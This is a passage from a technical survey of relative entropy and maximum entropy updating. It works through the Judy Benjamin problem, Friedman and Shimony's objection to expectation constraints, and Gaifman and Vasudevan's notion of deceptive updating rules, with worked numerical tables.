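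Van Fraassen expresses the message as a constraint on an expected value. He assigns scores of 0 to the Red Second area, 1 to the Red Headquarters area and 3/4 to Blue territory. The expected score is 3/4 exactly when the Headquarters area has three quarters of the probability of Red, because Blue's score of 3/4 doesn't move the average away from 3/4. The exponential form multiplies the prior probabilities of the three areas by 1, x and x^(3/4) respectively, and odds of 3 to 1 for Headquarters within Red require x = 3.

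| | Red Second | Red Headquarters | Blue | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Prior × weight | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.140 | 2.140 |
| Posterior | 0.1168 | 0.3505 | 0.5327 | 1 |

The message raised the probability of Blue from 0.5 to 0.533, even though the sender said he didn't know which territory Judy was in. If he had said 7/8 instead of 3/4, the probability would have risen to 0.578. Van Fraassen wondered whether the danger of being in the enemy's headquarters area was causing Judy "to indulge in wishful thinking".

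### Why the probability of Blue rises

The chain rule explains the result. Let r₀ be the old probability of Red and r the new one. The message fixes the probabilities conditional on Red, and d is the relative entropy of these new conditional probabilities from the old ones. The probabilities conditional on Blue keep their prior values, so they add nothing. That leaves

D(p‖q) = r log(r/r₀) + (1 − r) log[(1 − r)/(1 − r₀)] + r·d

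Without the last term, the minimum would be at r = r₀. The last term adds a cost of d for each unit of probability that stays in Red, so Judy can reduce D by moving some of it to Blue. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives

r/(1 − r) = e^(−d) · r₀/(1 − r₀)

The update multiplies the odds of Red by e^(−d). For Judy, d = ¾ log(3/2) + ¼ log(1/2) ≈ 0.131, so the odds of Red fall from 1 to 0.877 and its probability falls to 0.467. Because d is positive whenever a message changes the conditional probabilities, every such message lowers the odds of Red, for any prior and any number of areas within Red. For the same reason, the doctor's probability of no improvement rose to 0.505 when she compared partial with complete improvement.

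If the officer announces a chance c for the Headquarters area, then d = log 2 + c log c + (1 − c) log(1 − c).

| Announced chance c | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.99 | Limit as c → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 0 | 0.020 | 0.131 | 0.368 | 0.637 | 0.693 |
| Probability of Blue | 0.500 | 0.505 | 0.533 | 0.591 | 0.654 | 0.667 |

As c approaches 0 or 1, d approaches log 2 and the odds of Red approach 1/2, so the probability of Blue approaches 2/3.

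### The argument against the update

A critic can set out the objection in four premises:

1. Judy accepts the officer's message, and it is all she learns.
2. The message has no bearing on whether she is in Blue territory.
3. If information has no bearing on a statement, the probability of that statement should not change.
4. The relative entropy update raises the probability of Blue.

It would follow that the update is wrong in this case, and so is not a correct general rule. Most people share the intuition behind the argument. Grove and Halpern (1997), in *Probability Update*, report that the seminar and conference audiences van Fraassen informally surveyed overwhelmingly wanted to keep the probability of Blue at 1/2. Grove and Halpern are also troubled that the update always raises the probability of Blue when c is not 1/2. If Judy knew that she was about to hear such a value, she could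 foresee the rise without knowing which value it was. Critics make the same complaint about other constraints.

A defender of the update can't easily reject the idea that irrelevant information should change nothing, since it is close to the principle of minimal updating. But Caticha's criterion is narrower and requires only that the probabilities conditional on Blue stay the same. The update satisfies this because the two Blue areas remain equally probable. Someone who expected minimal updating to preserve the total probability of Blue as well will find the updated value of 0.533 hard to accept, unless the message is relevant to Blue.

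### Williams's limiting case

P. M. Williams, who had shown that conditionalisation is a special case of minimising D, wrote to van Fraassen about the limiting case in which the officer announces a chance of 1. This tells Judy that she is not in the Red Second area, which is an event she can conditionalise on. Three equally probable areas remain, and two of them are Blue, so the probability of Blue is 2/3. The relative entropy update approaches the same value as the announced chance approaches 1.

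In this extreme case, the message does bear on Blue. If Judy's beliefs should vary continuously with c, the probability of Blue must start rising before c reaches 1. Van Fraassen added this point in a footnote to his paper, writing that it might be the beginning of the justification he had been looking for. In *A problem for relative information minimizers, continued* (1986), van Fraassen, Hughes and Harman then made agreement with conditionalisation at c = 0 and c = 1 their first requirement for an updating rule.

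Williams's argument is a good reply to the view that a message about Red can never affect the probability of Blue. It gives weaker support to the figure of 0.533, because a rule that kept the probability of Blue at 1/2 until c reached 0.9, and then raised it smoothly to 2/3, would also be continuous and agree with conditionalisation.

Douven and Romeijn (2011), in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, question the limiting case itself, denying that learning "if A, then B" always amounts to ruling out A without B. In their example, Sarah and Marian plan to have drinks at a hotel with a view. Sarah thinks they can sit inside if it rains, but Marian finds out that a wedding party will occupy the indoor area in that case. She tells Sarah that if it rains, they can't have their drinks there. Sarah should rule out having drinks there in the rain without becoming more confident that the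 weather will be dry.

Suppose Sarah gives rain a probability of 0.4 and a wedding party a probability of 0.1, and treats them as independent. If she only excludes the combination of rain and drinks, the remaining probability is 0.6 for dry weather and 0.04 for rain with a wedding party. Her probability of rain then falls to 0.04/0.64, or about 0.06, which is absurd. Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019), in *Learning From Conditionals*, reply that Sarah also learns from Marian's remark that something will keep them from sitting inside. Conditionalising on that as well leaves the probability of rain at 0.4.

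This reply saves conditionalisation, but it also shows that the same words can have different effects depending on the reason behind them. Sarah can work out what kind of reason Marian has, whereas Judy doesn't know why the officer favours the Headquarters area.

### Other measures of distance

Even if the probability of Blue should rise, it is unclear by how much. According to Eva and colleagues, the 1986 paper presented two other measures of distance that agree with Jeffrey's rule and seem just as conservative as relative entropy, but give different answers for Judy. Eva and colleagues derive the answers for four such measures, and the table adds a fifth, Σ q²/p.

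| Measure minimised | Blue when c = 3/4 | Blue as c → 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Σ p²/q | 0.556 | 0.667 |
| D(p‖q) | 0.533 | 0.667 |
| Hellinger distance, Σ (√p − √q)² | 0.517 | 0.667 |
| D(q‖p) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Σ q²/p | 0.464 | 0 |

These measures all belong to the η family from the dispute over the Shore–Johnson axioms, with η equal to 1, 0, −½, −1 and −2. Williams's continuity argument excludes every measure with η at or below −1, including D(q‖p) and Σ q²/p, but allows all the others. Someone who accepts his argument therefore needs a separate reason, such as consistency when updating in stages, to choose 0.533 over 0.517 or 0.556.

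### Keeping Blue at one half

Douven and Romeijn keep the probabilities of Red and Blue at 1/2 each, set the odds within Red to 3 to 1 for Headquarters, and leave the probabilities conditional on Blue and on each Red area unchanged. Together these requirements fix the posterior at 1/8 for Red Second, 3/8 for Red Headquarters and 1/2 for Blue. Judy can reach it by Jeffrey's rule with these three probabilities as input. This was surprising because philosophers had used the problem to motivate a search for other rules. Minimising D(q‖p) under the officer's constraint gives the same posterior, in line with the theorem of Dominiak and colleagues about comparisons between two events.

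The solution assumes, without independent argument, that the message is irrelevant to Blue. *Regression to the Mean and Judy Benjamin* (McCutcheon 2020) raises a harder problem for it. Suppose the officer has excluded only the Red Second area. He could say that if Judy is in Red territory, she is certainly not in the Second area, and Douven and Romeijn would keep Blue at 1/2. He could also say that if she is not in the Red Headquarters area, she is certainly not in the Red Second area. By the same reasoning, this message is irrelevant to whether she is in Red Headquarters, so that area should stay at 1/4 and Blue should rise to 3/4. If he would send either message in exactly the same circumstances, Judy shouldn't draw such different conclusions from them.

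Douven and Romeijn don't apply their rule to every conditional. In another example, Kate suspects that Henry robbed a jeweller, but strongly doubts that he could shoot anyone. When an inspector tells her that if Henry robbed the jeweller, he also shot him, she becomes less confident that Henry was the robber. For such cases, Douven and Romeijn use a Hellinger distance with a weight on each possibility. A larger weight means the person is more reluctant to change that possibility's probability. The weights can greatly affect the result. In one numerical example, the "if" part of a conditional has a prior probability of 0.8, and someone learns that the odds for the "then" part are 3 to 1. With equal weights, the probability of the "if" part falls to 0.71, but with weights of 100 on the possibilities where the "then" part is true, it falls to 0.13. Douven and Romeijn accept that choosing the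 weights may take skill rather than a further rule.

Eva and colleagues want a single rule and argue for D(q‖p) on grounds of accuracy. They ask which of the allowed posteriors Judy would expect to be most accurate, judging by her old probabilities. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, the penalty for giving probability p to the area where she really is equals −log p. Her expected penalty is then

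−½ log r − ½ log(1 − r) + a term that depends only on c

and it is lowest at r = 1/2. Other reasonable scoring rules exist, but Eva and colleagues combine two theorems to show that only this one leads to a measure that always agrees with Jeffrey's rule. A critic could object that Judy is judging accuracy by her old probabilities just after accepting that they were wrong about Red.

Eva and colleagues' answer also jumps at c = 1. The probability of Blue stays at 1/2 if the officer gives the Second area any chance, however small, but rises to 2/3 if he excludes it, because they then conditionalise. They defend treating the two cases differently on the grounds that only certainty rules out a possibility. But it is strange that the difference between a one-in-a-billion chance and no chance should change Judy's probability for Blue so much.

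Eva and colleagues accept that learning some conditionals should change the probability of their "if" part. For example, a scientist who expects a certain experimental result, and learns that one of her theories makes it likely, should become more confident in that theory. They handle this by requiring the theory's probability to rise, and then minimising D(q‖p). But D(q‖p) is lowest when the theory keeps its old probability, which this strict inequality excludes. No allowed posterior is therefore the closest to the prior, so the method gives the direction of the change but not its size.

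If Judy adds the constraint that the probability of Blue stays at 1/2, then minimizing D(p‖q), D(q‖p) or any other measure in the class that contains them gives 1/8, 3/8 and 1/2. A defender of relative entropy can therefore reach the popular answer whenever Judy has reason to think that the message is irrelevant to Blue, but Judy has to add that constraint herself.

### How the message came to be sent

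Grove and Halpern doubt that the message is a constraint on Judy's beliefs. When the officer speaks, Judy's own probability for the Headquarters area given Red is 1/2, so his statement is false as a description of her beliefs, though it may well be true of his. She can then conditionalise on the event that he holds this belief, provided she has a prior over what he might believe.

They assume that headquarters has some probability distribution over the four areas, and that Judy begins by treating all such distributions as equally probable. Headquarters always announces its probability of Red Headquarters given Red, truthfully and to within a small margin, and never sends any other kind of message. Judy trusts headquarters, so her probability for each area is the average of the probabilities that headquarters might have, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

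Under these assumptions, Judy's distribution for b, the probability that headquarters gives to Blue, has density 6b(1 − b). The share of Red's probability that headquarters gives to the Headquarters area is independent of b and uniform between 0 and 1. Learning this share therefore doesn't change her distribution for b, which has a mean of 1/2, so her probability for Blue stays at 1/2 whatever share the officer announces.

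This also holds as c approaches 1, because an announced chance of 1 only means that the officer's figure is very close to 1. McCutcheon's calculations show why the answer differs from Williams's. If Judy learns that headquarters gives the Red Second area a probability below some tiny number, her probability for Blue approaches 2/3. That probability could be tiny because headquarters gives little probability to Red as a whole, so the news favours Blue. If she learns instead that the Headquarters area has nearly all of Red's probability, the news fits large and small totals for Red equally well, and her probability for Blue stays at 1/2.

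This result depends entirely on the independence between the share and the total, which comes from Judy's prior over what headquarters believes. McCutcheon finds this prior unrealistic. Under it, headquarters is over 390 times as likely to give Blue a probability between 0.267 and 0.268 as one below 0.001, yet an officer with good evidence that the patrol is in Red territory would give one below 0.001.

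Another model of headquarters makes Blue more probable. Suppose Judy imagines the map as a fine grid of equal squares, and that headquarters has marked a set of them as her possible locations, all equally probable. Before the message, she thinks every set is equally likely. She then learns that the set has three times as many squares in Red Headquarters as in Red Second. Most of the sets that fit contain about 61 per cent of Red Headquarters' squares, 20 per cent of Red Second's and half of Blue's. The probability of Blue rises to about 0.55, and it approaches 2/3 as c approaches 1. This supports the relative entropy update in raising the probability of Blue, but not the exact value it gives.

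Neither model includes the officer's reasons, which could matter more than either. Suppose Judy mentioned seeing a river, and the officer knows that it is visible from 60 per cent of the Red Headquarters area and 20 per cent of the Red Second area. That would explain his odds of 3 to 1. By Bayes' theorem, her probability of being in Blue depends on how much of Blue has a view of the river:

| Share of Blue with a view of the river | 20% | 40% | 46% | 60% |
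|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of Blue | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

In all these cases the officer could truthfully say that he didn't know which territory she was in, and that if she was in Red, the chance that she was in the Headquarters area was 3/4.

The other things the officer might have said matter even at c = 1. Bovens (2010), in *Judy Benjamin is a Sleeping Beauty*, considers this case with a fully reliable source and compares it to a puzzle in which experimenters wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, without her remembering any earlier waking. He argues that heads and Red should both have probability 1/3, which makes Blue 2/3. Bovens and Ferreira (2010), in *Monty Hall drives a wedge between Judy Benjamin and the Sleeping Beauty*, withdraw the argument, pointing out that when we are told something, we also learn that we were told it rather than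 something else we might have been told.

For example, suppose the officer knows exactly where Judy is. If his job is to report whether she is in the Red Second area, then hearing that she isn't raises the probability of Blue to 2/3. But suppose his job is to name one Red area where she is not, and he picks at random when she is in neither. He then has to name the Second area if she is in Red Headquarters, but names it only half the time if she is in Blue. Hearing him name it therefore leaves the probability of Blue at 1/2.

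McCutcheon applies the same idea to the original message. If the officer only ever reports the odds within Red, the relative entropy update can't be right, since nearly every report would raise Blue and none would lower it. But the officer also says he doesn't know whether Judy is in Red, which implies that he hasn't ruled out Blue. If he would have told her had he ruled it out, then his remark is some evidence for Blue. McCutcheon argues that the update still raises Blue too much, because it doesn't account for how evidence usually eliminates small areas more easily than large ones, so that a small area that survives should gain more probability than a large one. He compares this to a poker player with 2 per cent of the chips, whose chances look better if she is still in the game a few minutes later.

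McCutcheon tested this with a simulated game in which four equally matched players, one for each area, start with $250 each and play for small random stakes. A player's share of the money represents the officer's probability for that area, and playing more hands represents gathering more evidence. He then averaged Blue's share over the moments when Red Headquarters held about three quarters of Red's money. The average was about 0.527 when games could run to 75,000 hands and 0.492 when they could run to 250,000. The answer therefore depends on how much evidence Judy thinks the officer has, and McCutcheon concludes that the problem has no canonical solution. His game is only one model of how evidence accumulates, but it shows that plausible histories of evidence can leave Blue's probability above or below 1/2.

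Vasudevan (2020), in *Entropy and Insufficient Reason*, defends the relative entropy answer with an account on which Judy charitably assumes that the officer's report leaves out nothing relevant, rather than trying to be as uncertain as possible. McCutcheon (2019), in *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin*, responds with an example that favours minimising D(q‖p) instead, and gives a different account of what the relative entropy update assumes. Judy's charitable assumption would be reasonable if the officer had finished a considered report, but it is harder to justify when the radio has just failed, since he may have been about to add something about Blue.

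Huisman (2014), in *On Indeterminate Updating of Credences*, argues that the rational response to a message like Judy's is in general a family of posteriors rather than a single one. This suits a case where Judy knows the figures for the river in Red but has no idea how much of Blue has a view of it, since her probability for Blue could then be anything from 0 to 0.71. Huisman extends the proposal to every kind of information that people usually handle by minimising relative entropy, so it would also replace the single answer to the Brandeis die with a family of answers.

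## Expectation constraints as things one might learn

Judy Benjamin could foresee that the officer's message would lower her probability of being in Red territory. Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony had made a similar complaint about expected values in 1971. They treated "the expected value is r" as something a person might learn, and asked whether the person's probabilities before and after learning it were consistent with each other.

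Conditionalisation always passes this test. If a forecast has a 0.4 chance of raising someone's probability of rain to 0.8, and otherwise lowers it to 0.3, her probability today should be 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5. In general, today's probability of any event A must equal the average of the updated ones:

q(A) = Σ P(r)·p_r(A)

Here p_r is the posterior after learning r, and P(r) is the probability of learning it. When r is an expected value, P(r) is a higher-order probability, which is a probability of statements about other probabilities. Gaifman and Vasudevan suggest that those other probabilities could be, for example, the objective chances of a die, an expert's opinions, or the person's own later beliefs. They can't be her present beliefs, because someone with definite probabilities isn't uncertain about what they are. A higher-order probability supports an updating rule if the posteriors,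 weighted by P(r), average to the prior and it gives some chance to a change of belief.

### The three-sided die

Suppose someone gives each face of a die with scores 1, 2 and 3 a probability of 1/3, and then learns that the expected score is r. The relative entropy update gives the faces probabilities proportional to 1, x and x², where x depends on r. The probability of a two is therefore

p₂ = x/(1 + x + x²) = 1/(x + 1 + 1/x)

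For positive x, the sum x + 1/x is at least 2, and equals 2 only when x = 1. So p₂ is at most 1/3, and equals 1/3 only when r = 2. The average of numbers that never exceed 1/3 can be 1/3 only if all the weight is on 1/3. Her starting probabilities can therefore equal the average of the updated ones only if she was already certain that r would be 2. Someone who assigned equal probabilities because she knew nothing about the die would have to be certain of its expected score.

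A Bayesian who starts with the same probabilities can avoid this. Suppose she thinks every set of chances for the three faces is equally likely, and conditionalises on the true expected score, r. The chance of a two could then be anything from 0 to 1 − |r − 2|, and her new probability for a two is the midpoint of that range.

| Probability of a two when r is | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
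| Conditionalising on r | 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Relative entropy update | 0 | 0.268 | 0.333 | 0.268 | 0 | 0.288 |

The averages cover all values of r, weighted by her probabilities for them. Conditionalising raises the probability of a two when r is close to 2, which offsets the decreases at other values. The relative entropy update also lowers this probability at some values of r, but never raises it.

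Friedman and Shimony's own example was a physical system with n energy states. Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, restates the conclusion for this system. A person who knows only the energies gives each state a probability of 1/n. That person would have to be certain that the surroundings the system is in equilibrium with are infinitely hot, since only an infinite temperature makes all the states equally probable.

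### Shimony's general theorem

The 1971 proof needed an outcome whose value equals the average of all the values, as 2 does here. An ordinary die has no face with 3.5 spots, so the proof didn't apply to it. *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities* (Shimony, 1973) removed this restriction with a short argument about curves.

The update multiplies the prior probability of outcome i by exp(−λfᵢ)/Z, where λ and Z depend on r. Let w(y) be the average of exp(−λy)/Z over the possible values of r. The updated probabilities average to the prior probabilities only if w(fᵢ) = 1 for every outcome. The curve exp(−λy) bends upwards unless λ is zero, so w also bends upwards unless λ is certain to be zero. Such a curve can meet a horizontal line at most twice, so w can't equal 1 at three different values of f. If f has at least three values, then, no higher-order probability supports the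 update unless it makes λ certain to be zero.

Shimony assumed a uniform prior, but the same argument works for any prior that gives positive probability to at least three values of f. If f has only two values, the constraint gives a new probability for an event, so the update is Jeffrey's rule and the conflict disappears.

### When r is the average of a sample

Perhaps the trouble comes from talk of learning an expected value. In the Brandeis problem, the person is told the average of many throws, which is an ordinary event. For this reading, Seidenfeld proved in the third result of his 1986 paper that no exchangeable model reproduces the maximum entropy probabilities for the next throw when the constraint is a sample average. A probability model for a series of throws is exchangeable if reordering the results of a sequence doesn't change its probability.

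For the three-sided die with equal starting probabilities, this follows from the averaging argument. Suppose a model always gives the maximum entropy probabilities for throw n + 1 once the average of the first n throws is known. Its starting probability of a two on that throw is 1/3, so the average of the first n throws must be certain to be 2. By exchangeability, the same is true of the average of throws 2 to n + 1. The two sets differ only in that one includes throw 1 and the other throw n + 1, so those two throws must always be equal. The same argument applies to any pair of throws, so every throw must be a two, which contradicts the starting probability of 1/3.

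Giving up the equal starting probabilities doesn't help with small samples. If the first throw is a one, the sample average is 1 and the rule makes a one certain on the next throw. If the first throw is a two, the average is 2 and the rule gives each face probability 1/3. A one followed by a two would therefore be impossible, but a two followed by a one would be possible unless twos never occurred.

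There is a model that works for extremely long samples. Someone might be sure that the chances of a one, a two and a three are proportional to 1, x and x², without knowing x. She can learn x from a long enough run, and her probabilities for the next throw will then be the maximum entropy ones. But unless she is sure at the start that x = 1, her initial probability for a two is below 1/3, so the uniform distribution in the formula isn't her prior.

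### Do the two statements mean the same?

In the first published reply, *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, Tribus and Motroni (1972) worked through a case with seven outcomes. They pointed out that stating that the expected value equals the midpoint of the range leads to the same distribution as stating that there is no reason to prefer any outcome. They concluded that the two statements "say the same thing", so being certain of one is no stranger than accepting the other.

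Friedman replies that the statements lead to the same distribution only for someone who already uses Jaynes's rule, which is the rule in dispute. He also thinks they plainly differ, since one reports evidence about the expected value and the other reports no evidence. For example, suppose two people give each face of the three-sided die a probability of 1/3, one because she knows nothing and the other because a reliable laboratory has measured an expected score of 2. If the next 1,000 throws average 2.5, the first should change her mind about the die, while the second has reason to suspect a fault in the throwing or the records.

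The objection depends on the middle outcome, whose probability can never rise and will fall for almost any value learned. As Friedman adds, it doesn't require two statements to share a distribution.

Gage and Hestenes tried to derive the certainty directly. They argued that because a uniform distribution has an expected energy equal to the plain average of the energies, that value has probability 1. Friedman answers that they confuse a person's present estimate with certainty that evidence won't change it. If the step were valid, he says, it would be hard to see how evidence could ever give a Bayesian a new expected value.

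### Is the certainty reasonable?

Arthur Hobson accepted the conclusion in 1972 and extended it to a wide class of cases. He applied the maximum entropy rule to whole sequences of throws. If the background data don't link one throw to another, the rule makes the throws independent, and the law of large numbers makes the long-run average certain. Someone who knows nothing about a three-sided die would assign a probability of less than one in 10,000 to 1,000 throws averaging more than 2.1. Hobson argued that such certainty is relative to the data, and that predictions from incomplete data can be wrong.

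Shimony tests this on an ordinary cubical die about which nothing else is known. If the die's centre of mass is closer to one face, the opposite face comes up more often, and for most positions of the centre of mass the long-run average isn't 3.5. Hobson's conclusion therefore requires giving probability zero to most of the places where the centre of mass might be. Someone who knows only the die's shape needn't spread their belief evenly over its interior, but they can't reasonably exclude nearly all of it. This applies especially to followers of Jaynes, who insists on admitting ignorance.

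Hobson could reply that repeated throws of one die are linked, so his theorem doesn't apply to them. Shimony thinks this reply would be sensible, but it wouldn't defend Jaynes's position, because the 1971 argument applies the rule only to a single throw. Shimony makes the same complaint about data that don't specify whether the trials involve the same object, since those trials could still be linked.

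Shimony's answer seems decisive for dice. Hobson's defence shows that the certainty follows consistently from applying the rule to sequences, but this gives a critic another reason to doubt that the rule should be applied to them.

### Jaynes's denial

Friedman and Shimony had themselves suggested avoiding the difficulty by denying that "the expected value is r" has a probability. In a brief reply that Gaifman and Vasudevan quote, Jaynes agreed that the statement couldn't have a well-defined probability, writing "Of course it cannot be". He asked for propositions and a sample space precise enough to make a determinate problem.

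The denial is right if the expected value is only a feature of one's own present distribution, because then it isn't a fact about the world that one could be uncertain of. But this interpretation doesn't fit the cases people want the rule for. Someone waiting for a laboratory to measure a die's long-run average is waiting to learn a fact about the die, and can ask how likely that average is to be above 2.

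Jaynes's own practice allows questions about how probable an expectation constraint is. *The Laplace-Jaynes approach to induction* (Porta Mana, Månsson and Björk, 2007) quotes his warning that a prior over chances does not introduce a "probability of a probability". On this account, the chances are convenient labels for hypotheses, and each label equals the probability that its hypothesis assigns. One can therefore put a prior over hypotheses about the die and ask how probable it is that the expected score under the true hypothesis is above 2. The condition on averages still applies when the higher-order probability is redescribed as a probability of hypotheses.

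Friedman also worries that no finite amount of evidence can fix an expected value exactly. Perhaps one learns only that it lies in some interval. For the three-sided die, the rule then keeps the uniform distribution if the interval includes 2, and otherwise adopts the distribution for the end nearest to 2, so the probability of a two still can't rise. The starting probabilities are consistent with the later ones only if the interval is certain to include 2, in which case the evidence never changes the probabilities.

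### Total ignorance and knowing what matters

Caticha returned to the paradox in 2012. He thinks it compares two states of knowledge that people wrongly equate. One is knowing nothing about the die, which calls for equal probabilities. The other is knowing that the expected score r is the relevant quantity but not its value. In the second state, one should find the maximum entropy distribution for each r and average them. If every r from 1 to 3 is equally likely, the average probabilities of one, two and three are 0.382, 0.236 and 0.382. Someone in this state has reason to think the die is biased against the two, but doesn't know by how much.

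He supports this with an argument from symmetry. If the faces marked 1, 2 and 3 are given the new scores 2, 3 and 1, the face marked 1 has the middle score, and averaging over the unknown expected score makes that face the least probable instead. Someone who knows nothing about the die has no reason to prefer either set of scores, so she shouldn't use either. The thermodynamic version has the same solution. That a system is in thermal equilibrium at an unknown temperature is itself information, and someone who lacks it has no reason to think that expected energy matters, or even that the system has a temperature.

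This settles the matter for someone who knows which quantity is relevant, because her prior should never have been uniform and the averaged prior makes her probabilities consistent. The problem remains for someone who knows nothing about the die and then hears that its expected score is 2.5. Under Caticha's classification of constraints, she should ignore the expected score until she hears its value, so her probability for a two starts at 1/3 and falls to 0.268. If she knew beforehand that she would be told a value, she could foresee that this probability wouldn't rise whatever the value was, and Friedman and Shimony's argument would apply to her. To avoid that argument, Caticha would have to say either that knowing a value is coming already makes a two less likely, or that she shouldn't update on a value whose relevance she doesn't know.

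### Bayesian updating without entropy

Davis (2015), in *Exponential Family Models from Bayes' Theorem under Expectation Constraints*, argues that there is no conflict, because Bayes' theorem itself leads to the exponential form. The theorem multiplies the probability of an outcome u by P(E|u)/P(E) when one learns evidence E. Davis assumes that this factor depends only on the outcome, the function f and its stated expected value F. He also requires the answer to be the same whether one reasons about the outcomes or directly about the values of f, and whether one updates independent systems separately or together. He derives a factor of exp(−λf)/Z from these conditions without maximising anything.

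Davis misapplies the requirement about independent systems. For the separate updates he uses the expected value for each system, but for the joint update he uses only their sum. Suppose two three-sided dice have expected scores of 2.5 and 1.5. Someone who learns both values should change her probabilities for both dice, but if she learns only that the values add up to 4, she can keep every probability at 1/3, because those probabilities already give that sum. Because Davis treats the two pieces of information as equivalent, his equations, taken literally, make λ the same for every F, and no single λ can satisfy every constraint.

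Even if the derivation were sound, its result would concern one piece of evidence at a time, whereas the critics consider all the values that someone might learn. If exactly one value of F will be reported, the probabilities of the possible reports must add up to one for each outcome. The average of Davis's factor over all the reports is then 1 for every outcome, which Shimony proved impossible. A single report can have the likelihood that Davis gives it, but other possible reports, or the absence of any report, must then make a two more probable. Davis assumes a form for the likelihood of each report without checking that these likelihoods add up to one for each outcome, but the critics assume only that one of the reports will arrive.

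Foley and Scharfenaker avoid the problem, because their prior over sets of frequencies makes the averages come out right automatically.

### Deceptive updating

A defender can still respond to all these arguments by rejecting higher-order probabilities, since it is a lot to ask that someone have a probability for the expected score being between 2.2 and 2.3. Gaifman and Vasudevan therefore raise an objection that doesn't need them. They call an updating rule deceptive, for a given prior and family of constraints, if there is an event whose probability falls whenever the update changes anything. On the three-sided die, "two" is such an event.

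The value of r might already be written on a piece of paper that the person can pay to see. If she would pay anything to see it, she thinks it might change her beliefs. Any change would lower her probability of a two, so 1/3 is already too high by her own standards. If she would pay nothing, she must be sure that the paper won't change her beliefs, and then she has no use for an updating rule. The argument requires her to understand her own rule and admit that she might learn something, but not to assign a probability to any value of r.

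This fault can lose her money if she bets. While her probability for a two is 1/3, she should accept a £1 bet on a two at odds of 2 to 1. If the number on the paper turns out to be 2.5, her probability drops to 0.268, and she should be willing to stake £2 against a two to win 73p. If a two comes up, the bets cancel. Otherwise she loses 27p overall. She can't come out ahead, whatever number is on the paper.

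Some philosophers reject arguments from bets made at different times, since a person may have good reasons to change her mind in between. Gaifman and Vasudevan reply that she should have to name such a reason, because the passing of time isn't one. They also give a version of the argument in which she makes all the bets at the start, with some called off unless r falls in a certain range. For the three-sided die, this version needs infinitely many bets, because her new probability can be as close to 1/3 as one likes. It therefore also requires the assumption that someone who accepts every finite part of a series of bets should accept the whole series.

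Gaifman and Vasudevan's theorems cover two kinds of constraint. One kind fixes a conditional probability. For these constraints, the relative entropy update is deceptive for every prior that gives each outcome a positive probability, and the event that makes it deceptive is the condition itself, as with Judy's probability of Red. Seidenfeld proved this first, but their new proof also covers the rule that minimises Σ p²/q.

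When the prior is uniform and the information fixes the expected value of a quantity f, deceptiveness depends on f. An event's probability can fall for every new expected value only if the average of f over the event's outcomes equals the average over all outcomes. It is certain to fall if the event also consists of every outcome with f between two limits and isn't the whole list. On an ordinary die, "two to five" meets both conditions. Its prior probability is 0.667, and an expected value of 4.5 lowers it to 0.598. Moving probability from a three to a six changes the average three times as much as moving it to a four, so the update moves some probability from the middle to the ends.

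With faces that score 1, 2 and 4, the whole list is the only event with the overall average of 7/3, so the update isn't deceptive. An expected score of 2, for example, raises the probability of a two from 0.333 to 0.346. But Shimony's theorem still applies, so no higher-order probability supports the update. Gaifman and Vasudevan regard deceptiveness as the worse fault because every deceptive rule lacks higher-order support, but not every rule that lacks it is deceptive.

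The die with faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7, which they give as an example of a harmless case, is not harmless. The faces 2, 4 and 5 average 11/3, as do all six together, and the probability of that trio falls for every expected value other than 11/3. Because the trio omits 3, this case is slightly outside what their theorem covers, but it agrees with a stronger version that they thought worth investigating.

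### Choosing a prior, and how Jaynes escapes

Gaifman and Vasudevan also show a problem for someone choosing his first probabilities. Suppose a bag contains apples and pears, and a man will soon learn what share of the apples are expensive. If he uses maximum entropy, he already knows that he will give an apple at most a 1/2 chance of being drawn next. If he asks instead what share of the pears are expensive, he knows that he will give an apple at least a 1/2 chance. His choice of question can therefore influence whether he prefers to bet on an apple or a pear.

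The same can happen with a die. If someone learns the expected number of spots, her probability for "two to five" will be at most 2/3. If she scores the faces from one to six as 4, 5, 6, 1, 2 and 3 and learns the expected score instead, that probability will be at least 2/3. Caticha uses this fact in his example of relabelled faces to show that an ignorant person should ignore both scores. Gaifman and Vasudevan use it against anyone who picks one of the scores arbitrarily and calls the result her degrees of belief.

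They think neither charge applies to Jaynes, given how he used the rule. On their reading, he used it only to choose a prior, and only when he could judge that the constraints included all the physical influences at work. When an objector asked what the physics of dice had to do with the exponential answer, Jaynes (1978), in *Where Do We Stand on Maximum Entropy?*, pointed to the material removed to make the pips. Opposite faces differ by one, three and five pips, so he expected the differences p₄ − p₃, p₅ − p₂ and p₆ − p₁ to be in the ratio 1:3:5. The probabilities would then rise in equal steps, but further assumptions about how people make dice led him to expect a curve that bends upwards.

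The probability of "two to five" is exactly 2/3 if the probabilities of the faces change in equal steps from one to six, and below 2/3 if they curve upward. Someone who knows this much about the die has a reason to give "two to five" a probability of at most 2/3 before she hears any average. She also has a reason to use the number of spots rather than some other score.

This defence makes Jaynes's rule much less general. The rule no longer applies to someone who is told only that a die averaged 4.5, because she can't judge whether the number of spots captures everything that matters. The defence also doesn't cover the relative entropy update as a general way to revise beliefs, because on this reading Jaynes never revised a belief by minimising D.

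## Arguments from counting outcomes and from worst-case loss

Two other arguments for maximum entropy do not rely on axioms about how beliefs should change. The first is that nearly all long sequences of die throws with a given average have frequencies close to the maximum entropy probabilities. The second is that if someone must announce probabilities knowing only the average, the maximum entropy probabilities give her the best guarantee against a large loss.

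### Counting sequences

Suppose someone throws a die N times and writes down the results in order. The number of sequences in which each face i has frequency fᵢ is

W = N!/[(Nf₁)!(Nf₂)!…(Nf₆)!]

For large N, Stirling's approximation gives log W ≈ N·H(f), so the number of sequences W grows roughly like exp(N·H(f)). Because N multiplies the entropy in the exponent, a small difference in entropy changes W by a very large factor.

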